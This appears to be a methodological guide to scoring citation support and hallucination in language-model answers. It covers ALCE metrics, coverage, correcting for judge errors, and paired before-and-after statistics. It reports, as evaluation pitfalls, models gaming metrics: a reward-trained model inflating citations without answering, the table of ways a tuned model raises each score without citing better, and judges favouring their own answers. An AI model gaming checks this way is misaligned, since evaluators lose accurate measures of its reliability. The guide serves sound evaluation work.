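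### ALCE's recall and precision

ALCE treats each sentence as one statement. Let s be a statement and C the passages it cites. The judge's verdict φ(P, s) is 1 if the text P fully supports s and 0 otherwise.

- **Recall** of a statement is 1 if C isn't empty and φ(C, s) = 1, with all the cited passages joined together. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is **irrelevant** if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, the passage doesn't support the statement alone, and the other passages still support it when c is gone.
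- **Precision** of a citation is 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's recall R is the average score of its statements, and its precision P is the average score of its citations. F1, their harmonic mean, is 2PR/(P + R). If two cited passages each support a statement on their own, both count, because people often cite more than one source for an important claim.

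The answer about the fictional Ellwick bridge shows how this works:

| Sentence | Cited | Verdict | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voss designed the bridge, which opened in 1931 | 1, 2 | Supported, but needs both | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 2. A flood closed it for two years | 3 | Length of closure missing | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 3. Voss also designed the library | 2, 4 | Passage 4 supports it alone | 1 | 1 of 2 |
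| 4. Finest sight, 9,000 vehicles a day | none | No source | 0 | none |

Recall is 2/4, precision is 3/5 and F1 is about 0.55. In sentence 3, passage 2 is irrelevant because it covers only the bridge, and passage 4 supports the sentence without it.

If the model had cited all four passages after every sentence, recall would have stayed at 0.50, since no passage gives the length of the closure or the traffic figure, but precision would have fallen to 3/16 and F1 to 0.27. Citing every passage raises recall when the model would otherwise have missed one that supports its statement, so recall should be reported with precision. ALCE also allows at most three citations per statement.

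### Sentences that need no citation

Gao and colleagues found that almost every sentence in their models' answers needed a source, so ALCE counts every sentence. If sentence 4 were treated as needing no citation, recall would be 2/3 and F1 would rise to 0.63 for the same answer.

Two later papers try to exempt such sentences automatically, and they treat sentence 4 in opposite ways. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) leaves out any statement that has no citation and that the supplied passages, taken together, don't support. This rule is meant for common knowledge ("Humans can walk but cannot fly") and remarks that introduce the next point, but it also exempts sentence 4, because no passage mentions traffic. A model could therefore invent a figure without penalty by leaving it uncited.

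*WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang et al., 2024) exempts an uncited sentence only if the cited sentences in the rest of the answer entail it. An opening line saying that a papaya may taste bitter for several reasons passes this test if the answer then gives the reasons. Sentence 4 doesn't pass, so it counts as a failure. This rule is safer for a test of hallucination, although it will also penalise some harmless remarks. Whichever rule is used, the results should include the number of sentences it exempted for each model.

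### Averaging over answers or sentences

Suppose the same model's next answer is one sentence with one good citation. Averaging the two answers' recalls gives (0.50 + 1)/2 = 0.75, while pooling their five sentences gives 3/5 = 0.60. Precision is 0.80 when averaged and 0.67 when pooled.

ALCE averages scores within each answer and then across answers, which gives every question equal weight, whereas Qian and colleagues pool the statements from all answers, which gives longer answers more weight. Either method is defensible, but the two averages can move in opposite directions if fine-tuning makes some answers shorter and others longer. Citation precision is undefined for an answer that cites nothing, so the scoring program needs a rule for that case.

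### Partial support and duplicate sources

In the Ellwick answer, the citation after sentence 2 scores zero although passage 3 partly supports the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't recognise partial support. When they compared its results with human judgements, people had also rejected only 66% of the citations it marked as irrelevant. They tried prompting ChatGPT to detect partial support, but the results were poor.

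Deng and colleagues trained a small model to split each sentence into smaller claims. A source counts if it supports any of those claims and doesn't contradict the sentence, so passage 3 would count for sentence 2. To test this, they had their software add citations to summaries that people had already annotated. Splitting the sentences raised the share of human citations the software found from 73% to 82%, and its precision stayed at 82%.

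ALCE also goes wrong when two cited passages give the same information. Suppose a fifth passage, like passage 1, gives the year the bridge opened, and sentence 1 cites passages 1, 2 and 5. Neither passage 1 nor passage 5 supports the sentence alone, and removing either one leaves the sentence supported. ALCE therefore marks both as irrelevant, even though the sentence needs one of them.

Qian and colleagues fix this by counting a citation if it supports the statement alone, or if it completes a set of other citations that falls short without it. Passages 1 and 5 each complete passage 2, so all three count. (Anyone implementing this should follow the paper's text. Its printed formula leaves out the condition that the other citations fall short, and without that condition almost any citation on a supported sentence would pass.)

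Citations in the middle of a sentence cause a similar problem. *ALiiCE* describes a sentence with two claims, where one source supports both and another supports only the claim it follows. ALCE rejects the narrower source because the broader one supports the whole sentence. If each citation is checked against its own claim instead, both are accepted. This change raised precision from 67.2% to 74.2% for GPT-3.5's answers with such citations on one set of ambiguous questions. It lowered recall from 80.4% to 75.4% because citations elsewhere in the sentence no longer counted as support for each claim.

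The choice of formula may matter less for a before-and-after test than these cases suggest. Qian and colleagues scored six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of questions, before and after LoRA tuning. In all 18 comparisons, F1 moved in the same direction under ALCE's rules and the team's revised rules. Rankings of different models were less stable. On ASQA, which has the same kind of ambiguous questions, untuned Mistral-7B beat GPT-3.5 by 57.4 to 52.2 under ALCE's rules but lost by 59.4 to 60.0 under the revised ones.

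On one of the three sets, however, the revised precision was lower than ALCE's for all six tuned models. A more lenient test can't lower precision by itself, so something else in the calculation must have differed, perhaps the averaging. Running one scoring script on both models' answers is therefore safer than comparing a new score with a published one.

### Why support needs coverage

If the Ellwick answer consisted of sentence 1 alone, its recall, precision and F1 would all be 1, even though a reader who wanted the history of the bridge would not learn about the flood.

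Gao and colleagues used ASQA to test how high copying could push citation scores. Copying the top retrieved passage and citing it scored 99.4% for both recall and precision. Copying only its first two sentences scored 98.7% and slightly beat ChatGPT on a measure of fluency. But those two sentences covered only 18.9% of the short answers that a full reply should give, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

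Measuring coverage requires a list of what the answer should contain. ASQA comes with such a list, but open "why" and "how" questions need one made for them. Gao and colleagues had a language model draw three claims from a human-written answer to each of these questions, then checked how many of the claims were entailed by the answer being scored. ChatGPT scored 12.0% on this measure, and the copied top passage scored 3.0%. The two were almost level on ROUGE-L, an older score based on shared wording, at 20.6 and 19.1. Three claims can't cover everything a good answer might include, so the percentages are useful only for comparing systems on the same questions.

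*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 races, for which the list of facts can be complete. The sport publishes detailed timing data, and fixed rules can extract every fact that matters to a decision, such as the laps on which a driver stopped, the tyres fitted and the finishing position. Models received the data for a race and explained a team's decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese, without citing sources. Precision was the share of their claims that the data supported, and recall was the share of the listed facts that they stated correctly.

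These are the scores in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

In Portuguese, Grok had the highest precision but the lowest F1, while Claude had the lowest precision but the highest F1. Grok's margins were tiny on both measures, but Claude's lead on F1 was large, and precision alone would not have shown it. The paper's abstract reports Grok's result without saying that it applies only to Portuguese. In English, Grok covered 84% of the facts and had the best F1 of any untuned model, although a content filter removed 71 of its English cases. Still, precision and F1 ranked the models differently in all three languages.

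When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved.

Fine-tuning raised coverage. Llama-3.2-1B, tuned on explanations of the same kind of decision, reached an F1 of 0.98 in English, higher than every untuned model. But software had written those training explanations from templates that state the listed facts, so the model learned to fill in templates that matched the test. Santillana says only questions outside the templates would show whether it learned more than that.

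Tuning can also improve citations while reducing coverage. Deng and colleagues tuned Baichuan2-13B to summarise Chinese web pages with citations, and its citation F1 rose from 47.4 to 69.8. But its average summary shrank from 200 characters to 132, and its summaries contained 42.1% of the claims in the reference summaries, down from 49.6%. Some of the gain in citation quality may therefore have come from covering less.

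### Coverage of the right sources

A good answer may also need to cite particular sources. In Chaganti's study of passage length, the correct sources for each task form a gold list. The main score, trustworthy coverage, is

(share of cited claims that their sources support) × (share of the gold list that the answer cites).

Chaganti calls the second factor "citation recall", but it isn't ALCE's recall. It doesn't depend on whether any statement has support. Deng and colleagues use the same name for yet another quantity. If the gold list for the Ellwick question held the four passages and a traffic survey that the model never cited, the three versions would give:

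| Source | What "citation recall" means | Ellwick answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Share of statements that their citations fully support | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Deng and colleagues | Share of the supplied passages supporting a statement, even partly, that it cites, averaged over statements | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Chaganti | Share of the gold list that the answer cites | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Trustworthy coverage would be 2/3 × 4/5, or about 0.53, because the sources support two of the three cited sentences.

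"Citation precision" has the same problem. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a shared task whose organisers define the term as the share of cited documents that appear on a gold list. Chaganti uses the same definition. When Chaganti's model received only papers from the list, its precision had to be 1.00, even though those papers did not support many of its claims.

Cutting claims can raise support while lowering coverage, so multiplying the two scores shows whether there was an overall gain. In a separate test on short reports, Chaganti added a step that dropped claims the sources didn't support. The supported share rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but the share of the gold list cited fell from 0.39 to 0.27. Trustworthy coverage, the product of the two, rose only from 0.17 to 0.18.

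Trustworthy coverage ignores claims without citations. In all eight of Chaganti's main runs, more than half of the sentences cited nothing, and ALCE would count each of those as a failure. In the run with 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper, the sources supported 58% of cited claims, but 54% of sentences had no citation, so ALCE's recall would probably have been below 0.3. Chaganti reports the uncited share separately, and anyone using trustworthy coverage should do the same.

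A model can also raise its coverage of a gold list by citing every document it receives. Guan guards against this with a crude baseline that adds the second-best document to every citation, whether or not it supports the sentence. A system described as good at combining sources should find more of the correct ones than this baseline does.

### A wrong answer, or a right answer with the wrong citation

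A statement can lack support because it is wrong, or because the model cited the wrong passage for a correct statement. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call these response failure and citation failure. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Answering "1960" is a response failure, and no citation could support it. Giving the right date without citing the document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital is a citation failure. The two need different remedies, because better citation training won't help a model that can't find the answer.

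To separate them, Buchmann and Gurevych use questions with known answers and known evidence. For the questions a model answers correctly, they measure the share of necessary documents it cites. They count the citations for each question in order, up to a limit, so adding more beyond that doesn't raise the score.

When one document held the answer, every tested model with at least 3 billion parameters cited that document in more than 95% of its correct answers. Llama-3.2-1B did so in 41% and 45% of its correct answers on the two sets of such questions. Questions that required linking facts from several documents were harder for all the models. On one such set, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the necessary documents overall and 76.1% when its answer was right, so its lower overall score was partly due to difficulty answering the questions.

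Scoring only correct answers means that each model is scored on different questions. On that same set, Qwen3-0.6B scored 50.0% and the larger Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.9%, but the smaller model's score covers only the 1.1% of questions it answered correctly, or about 27. A before-and-after comparison is better if it uses only the questions that both models answered correctly and reports how many there were.

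Many tests have no reference answers. For these, Deng and colleagues suggest scoring each statement twice, once against the passages it cites and once against everything in the prompt. This separates statements with the wrong citation, which fail only the first check, from ungrounded statements, which fail both.

The results for Baichuan2-7B show why this is worth the extra computation:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
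|---|---|---|
| Supported by the cited passages | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| Supported by any supplied passage | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The second row shows that the model's statements were supported by its documents about as well before tuning as after. Tuning taught the model to cite the documents it used, which is valuable, but about 18% of its statements still had no basis in them. The first row alone could give the false impression that tuning had removed most of the model's hallucinations.

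### How each score can rise without better citing

Copying can raise a tuned model's groundedness score, just as it did in ALCE's test. In Deng and colleagues' study, a tuned mT5-Large, an older and smaller model, had the highest score for support from any supplied passage, at 90.3%. They attribute this mainly to its tendency to copy the input instead of summarising what the user had asked about.

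Over-citing usually raises recall and lowers precision. Qian and colleagues tuned GLM-4-9B on one set of questions and tested it on ASQA, where its recall rose from 58.5% to 61.6% and its precision fell from 61.8% to 41.8%. Over-citing is the most likely explanation, but they don't report how many citations the model gave.

A raw count of citations is easy to inflate. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but not for correctness. Citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61. The share of replies that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%, largely because the longer replies hit the length limit before reaching the answer.

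Correct citations can also be unhelpful to the reader. Reviewers for *ALiiCE* found this in some answers whose citations scored well, and none of the scores below measures helpfulness.

| Score | What it measures | How a tuned model can raise it without citing better |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall (ALCE) | Share of statements that their citations fully support | Copy sentences from the passages, cite more passages per statement, or leave out hard statements |
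| Citation precision (ALCE) | Share of citations that help to support a statement | Copy, or make only simple statements that one passage covers |
| Groundedness (Deng and colleagues) | Share of statements that any supplied passage supports | Copy, or say less |
| Support among cited claims (Chaganti) | Share of cited claims that their sources support | Copy, or leave weak claims out or uncited |
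| Gold-list precision | Share of cited documents that are on the list | Cite only the one or two most obvious documents |
| Gold-list coverage | Share of the list that the answer cites | Cite everything the search returns |
| Trustworthy coverage | Support among cited claims × gold-list coverage | Copy and cite a sentence from every document, and leave weak claims uncited |
| Fact coverage (Santillana) | Share of the expected facts that the answer states | Copy long stretches of the source, or imitate the format behind the list |
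| Evidence cited when correct (Buchmann and Gurevych) | Share of necessary documents cited on correctly answered questions | Answer only the easy questions |
| Citations per answer | Number of citations | Over-cite |

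## Measuring the judge's own errors

Every support score depends on a judge's verdicts, and even the best judges make many mistakes. Evaluators describe those mistakes with sensitivity, the share of supported claims that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Both vary with the material, so published figures are a poor guide to a new test, and the evaluator has to measure them on the claims being tested.

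Let θ be the true share of supported claims, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The share that the judge passes is then

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term is the supported claims that the judge correctly passes, and the second is the unsupported claims that it passes by mistake. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, a model with no supported claims would score 20% and a perfect one would score 90%. The full range of true rates is compressed into those 70 points, so a true gain of 10 points looks like 7. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that the compression factor is Youden's J, an old measure of diagnostic tests equal to q₁ + q₀ − 1.

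### Labelling a sample by hand

To measure the judge's errors, the evaluator draws claims at random from both models' answers. Two people label each claim separately, without knowing which model wrote it or how the judge labeled it, and a third person settles disagreements. The evaluator should also report how often the first two people agreed, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

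If the judge passes most claims, a random sample will contain few rejected ones, so it helps to sample passed and rejected claims separately. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did something similar by spreading its sample evenly across the judge's scores. Its agreement figures therefore describe that sample rather than the raw output, and sensitivity and specificity calculated from such a sample have the same limitation.

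Suppose the judge passes 76% of a tuned model's claims, and people label 150 passed and 150 rejected ones:

| Judge's verdict | Share of all claims | People say supported | People say unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 76% | 142 | 8 |
| Rejected | 24% | 50 | 100 |

The raw counts give a sensitivity of 142/192, or 74%, and a specificity of 100/108, or 93%. Both are wrong, because rejected claims make up half of the sample but only 24% of the output. Weighting each row by its share of all claims gives a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 80%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that such estimates are valid because the sampling within each group is random and the weighting is correct, regardless of how the evaluator formed the groups.

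Splitting the labels evenly between groups is a reasonable default, because more elaborate divisions bring uncertain gains. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used judges' scores to decide which groups needed more labels. This reduced the mean squared error for 13 of 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports needing up to 12.9% fewer labels when the judge is much more reliable in one group than another.

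### Why raw agreement misleads

As with calling every citation real, a judge that passes every claim will usually agree with people if most claims are supported. But its specificity and J are both zero, so it would give every model the same score.

Accuracy and F1 can also mislead in less extreme cases. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable answers, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B had the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and the higher F1, mainly because acceptable answers were common. But A had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, so it would show more of any true difference between two models.

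Cohen's κ also depends on how common each label is and can be low for a good judge when one label is rare. Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem, although the estimate for the rarer label will be noisy. The results should include sensitivity and specificity, the number of labels used to calculate each, and raw agreement.

### Correcting the observed rate

The identity for p can be turned round to recover the true rate. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀), so

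θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It subtracts the false passes and then undoes the shrinking. Suppose the observed support rate rises from 0.70 to 0.76 after tuning, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 for both models:

| | Starting model | Tuned model |
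|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Calculation | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.70 |
| Corrected rate | 0.714 | 0.80 |

The gain grows from 6 points to 8.6. The corrected rates look more exact than they are, though, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. It starts from the variance

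[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of claims the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims that people labelled. The three terms cover uncertainty in the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, with small adjustments for small samples.

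With 2,000 scored claims per model, and human labels for 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims from each, the intervals are about 0.64 to 0.80 for the starting model and 0.73 to 0.89 for the tuned one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels, so even scoring an unlimited number of claims would narrow the starting model's interval only from about ±7.7 points to ±7.1.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide those labels. The interval is shortest when

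m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)],

which puts more labels where the judge errs more and where more of the claims lie. They suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten claims of each kind. For the starting model, the rule gives about 75 unsupported and 125 supported claims out of 200, and shortens the interval by only about 4%. Nobody knows which claims are supported until someone has read them, so in practice the evaluator can only aim for this split by sampling more passed or more rejected claims, and must then weight the results as before.

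### Prediction-powered estimates

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the judge. If the labelled claims are a random sample of the model's own output, the share that people found supported is already an unbiased estimate of the true rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from that share and uses the judge to reduce the noise:

estimate = human rate on labelled claims + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other claims − judge's pass rate on the labelled claims).

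If the judge passes 80% of the labelled claims but only 76% of the others, the labelled sample was probably a little too favourable, and the second term lowers the estimate. Plain PPI sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so it relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance of these methods, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. Their formulas give these 95% margins for the tuned model, if people label a random 200 of its 2,000 claims:

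| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| PPI | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found a similar result with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correction didn't beat using the same number of human labels directly for any of the judges. It can do better when the judge is accurate enough, as GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

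A weak judge adds little under any method. Chen, Lu and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, with human votes on 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost useless for a rate between 0 and 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The usual formula for a proportion gives widths of about 0.24 to 0.26 from the human votes alone, so the judges apparently did not improve precision.

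Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labels are old or come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues showed that PPI becomes biased if the labelled set has a different share of correct answers from the test set, while Rogan–Gladen stays reliable as long as sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. PPI++ is the better choice when each model has fresh labels. If the sample is split by verdict, the weighted share of supported claims, 0.76 × 142/150 + 0.24 × 50/150 = 0.80, needs no further correction. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library with estimators for both kinds of sample.

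### When fine-tuning changes the judge's errors

The corrected gain of 8.6 points assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models. Suppose its specificity on the tuned model's claims is only 0.60. The corrected rate after tuning is then

(0.76 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72,

and the gain over 0.714 nearly vanishes. Almost all of the observed improvement came from the judge accepting more unsupported claims.

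Such a change is plausible because fine-tuning often alters style and length. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five support judges and found that they relied heavily on wording shared between the claim and the source. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped most with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it. A tuned model that learned to copy a sentence and change one detail could therefore lower the judge's specificity, while one that learned to paraphrase could lower its sensitivity.

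Godbole and Jia also tried correcting some systems with error rates measured on another. These are the average errors, in percentage points, in one judge's estimates of the share of unsupported claims:

| Material | No correction | Error rates from another system | Threshold from another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Answers to web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
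| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

Borrowed error rates made the estimates worse on three of the four sets. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the average error reached 65.6 points when the rates came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which had too few unsupported claims to estimate the judge's accuracy on them. The last column shows the results of adjusting the judge's pass threshold until its overall rate matches people's. This worked better on all four sets but requires a judge that gives scores.

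Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how a borrowed correction can reverse a comparison. Two judges marked the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
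| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, which made Gemma look worse than Qwen even though it was better. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models widened this error. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma higher but greatly overstated its lead. When a judge is this poor (its J for Gemma was 0.09), the best remedy is a better judge or more human labels.

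In mathematics, the two models were almost level and the judge's J didn't clearly differ between them. Using Qwen's error rates for both models still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points. Finding no significant difference in J therefore isn't enough to justify sharing error rates, because a difference too small to detect in a calibration sample can still create a false result.

Fiedler's formula for the bias explains why. If q₀ and q₁ are off by Δq₀ and Δq₁ for a model whose true rate is θ, the corrected rate is off by

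[ θ·Δq₁ − (1 − θ)·Δq₀ ] / J,

where each Δ is the model's own value minus the borrowed one, and J comes from the borrowed values. In the support example, the true rate is 0.72 and the specificity is 0.20 lower than the borrowed figure, so the error is 0.28 × 0.20 / 0.70, or 8 points.

Estimating the judge's errors separately for each model takes more labels. If the judge were equally accurate on both models, one shared set of 200 random labels would give the 8.6-point gain a margin of about ±4 points. Separate sets of 200 would give about ±10 with Rogan–Gladen and ±6 with PPI++. These margins treat claims as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow. The shared margin also ignores the possibility that tuning changed the judge's errors, which the evaluator needs to rule out.

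Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's errors separately on short and long answers, then combining the corrected results, if length or style seems to affect the verdicts. This helps explain a change in accuracy but leaves fewer labels for each group. Whole-answer scores also need their own check. In Godbole and Jia's tests on one set of summaries, GPT-4-turbo understated the error rate by up to 12.9 points for single claims and 29.8 for whole summaries.

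### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour answers from its own model or related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that software could check, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own answers. That ratio overstates the practical effect, because 97% of all GPT-5's verdicts on those tests were correct. On medical conversations, GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges.

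Not every judge favours its own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges did after controlling for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of three models whose answers it studied. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B was harsher on its own family, passing 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 98% of Qwen's.

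A steady family preference matters less in a before-and-after test because the starting and tuned models normally belong to the same family. The greater risk is that the judge, or a close relative, generated the training answers. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges favour models trained on data they generated, which could raise only the tuned model's score. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also treats response style and post-training data as factors in self-preference. The safest judge comes from a family that played no part in the training data. A panel of judges from several families can help, but majority voting reduced the bias without removing it in Pombal and colleagues' tests. None of these tests measured verdicts on whether a cited source supports a claim, so human labels on both models' outputs are still the best check.

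### Keeping the judge fixed

The same version of the judge, with the same prompt and settings, needs to grade both models' answers. Leung and colleagues list the exact identifier of each judge they used and the service that ran it. This is good practice because a general name such as "GPT-5 mini" can cover more than one version. If the judge is an open model, the evaluator can keep a copy of its weights. Saving every answer, source text and verdict is also useful, since verdicts from judges that search the web can drift even during one run.

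If the judge has to change, the new judge must score the tuned model's answers and rescore the starting model's saved answers. When Leung and colleagues had two judges run the same relevance and support checks, GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.4%.

The human labels are still valid after the judge changes, because they describe the claims and their sources. Fiedler notes that the evaluator can run a new judge on the same labelled claims and measure its errors without paying for more labels. If the evaluator split the original sample by the old judge's verdicts, the calculation must keep the weights from that split, even where the new judge reaches a different verdict.

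## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

After judging, each test question has two verdicts, one on the starting model's answer and one on the tuned model's. The two models' totals will almost certainly differ even if fine-tuning did nothing, because a model's answers vary from run to run and any set of questions suits one model slightly better than another. The analysis has to separate a real change from this variation.

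### Pairing the answers by question

A hypothetical test has 500 closed-book questions. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one false claim, and as sound otherwise.

| | Tuned model sound | Tuned model hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model sound | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Starting model hallucinated | 22 | 78 | 100 |
| Total | 382 | 118 | 500 |

Hallucination rises from 20.0% to 23.6%. The two models got the same verdict on 438 questions, so the evidence about the direction of change comes from the other 62. If fine-tuning made no difference, each of those 62 would be as likely to go one way as the other, and about 31 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

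χ² = (40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) ≈ 5.2.

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and here the p-value is about 0.02. For a confidence interval, let b be the number of newly hallucinated answers, c the number of newly sound ones and n the number of questions. The standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or about 1.6 points. The 95% interval for the 3.6-point rise runs from about 0.5 to 6.7 points.

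Someone who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as independent samples. That would give a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval of −1.5 to 8.7, which includes zero, so the same answers would seem compatible with no change. The interval is wider because this calculation doesn't account for many questions being hard for both models or easy for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" and recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

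The free library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does these calculations from a table with one row per question and model. It uses an exact version of McNemar's test when fewer than 25 verdicts changed, and a slightly more cautious version for 25 or more. Here, the cautious version lowers the test statistic from 5.2 to 4.7 and raises the p-value to 0.03.

The interval also depends on which questions the evaluator wants the result to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals above are for the wider population, which is normally what matters because users will ask questions that aren't in the test. If the model would only ever face the 500 test questions, the interval could be narrower, because it would need to allow only for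 variation in the model's answers.

### Claims in the same answer

A test of long answers may yield thousands of claims, and it's tempting to treat each one as a separate observation. But a model that confuses a person with someone else will probably get most of that biography wrong, so the second false claim adds little to what the first one showed. The design effect estimates how much this matters:

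design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on claims in the same answer. If ρ is 0, the claims are independent. If it is 1, each answer is all right or all wrong and counts as one observation.

With 10 claims per answer and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 2,000 claims are equivalent to about 714 independent ones (2,000/2.8). At a hallucination rate of 20%, the 95% margin for one model is ±2.9 points, compared with ±1.8 for 2,000 independent claims. Increasing the total to 4,000 claims by having 20 in each of the same 200 answers would raise the equivalent number of independent claims to only about 833, while doubling the number of answers would raise it to about 1,430.

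Naive standard errors can be further off on real tests than in this example. Miller found that the correct standard errors for Anthropic models were three times as large as the naive ones on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, and nearly twice as large on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in ten languages.

A bootstrap over questions handles the grouping without an estimate of ρ:

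1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take both models' answers, with all their claims, citations and verdicts.
3. Recalculate both models' scores and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

If several questions rest on the same document or reword each other, step 1 should draw the whole group. If the scores are corrected for the judge's errors, each repetition must also redraw the human-labelled claims and redo the correction. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where the formulas work well. The bootstrap is useful for citation F1, rates that pool the claims from all answers, and products such as trustworthy coverage, because these have no equally simple formula.

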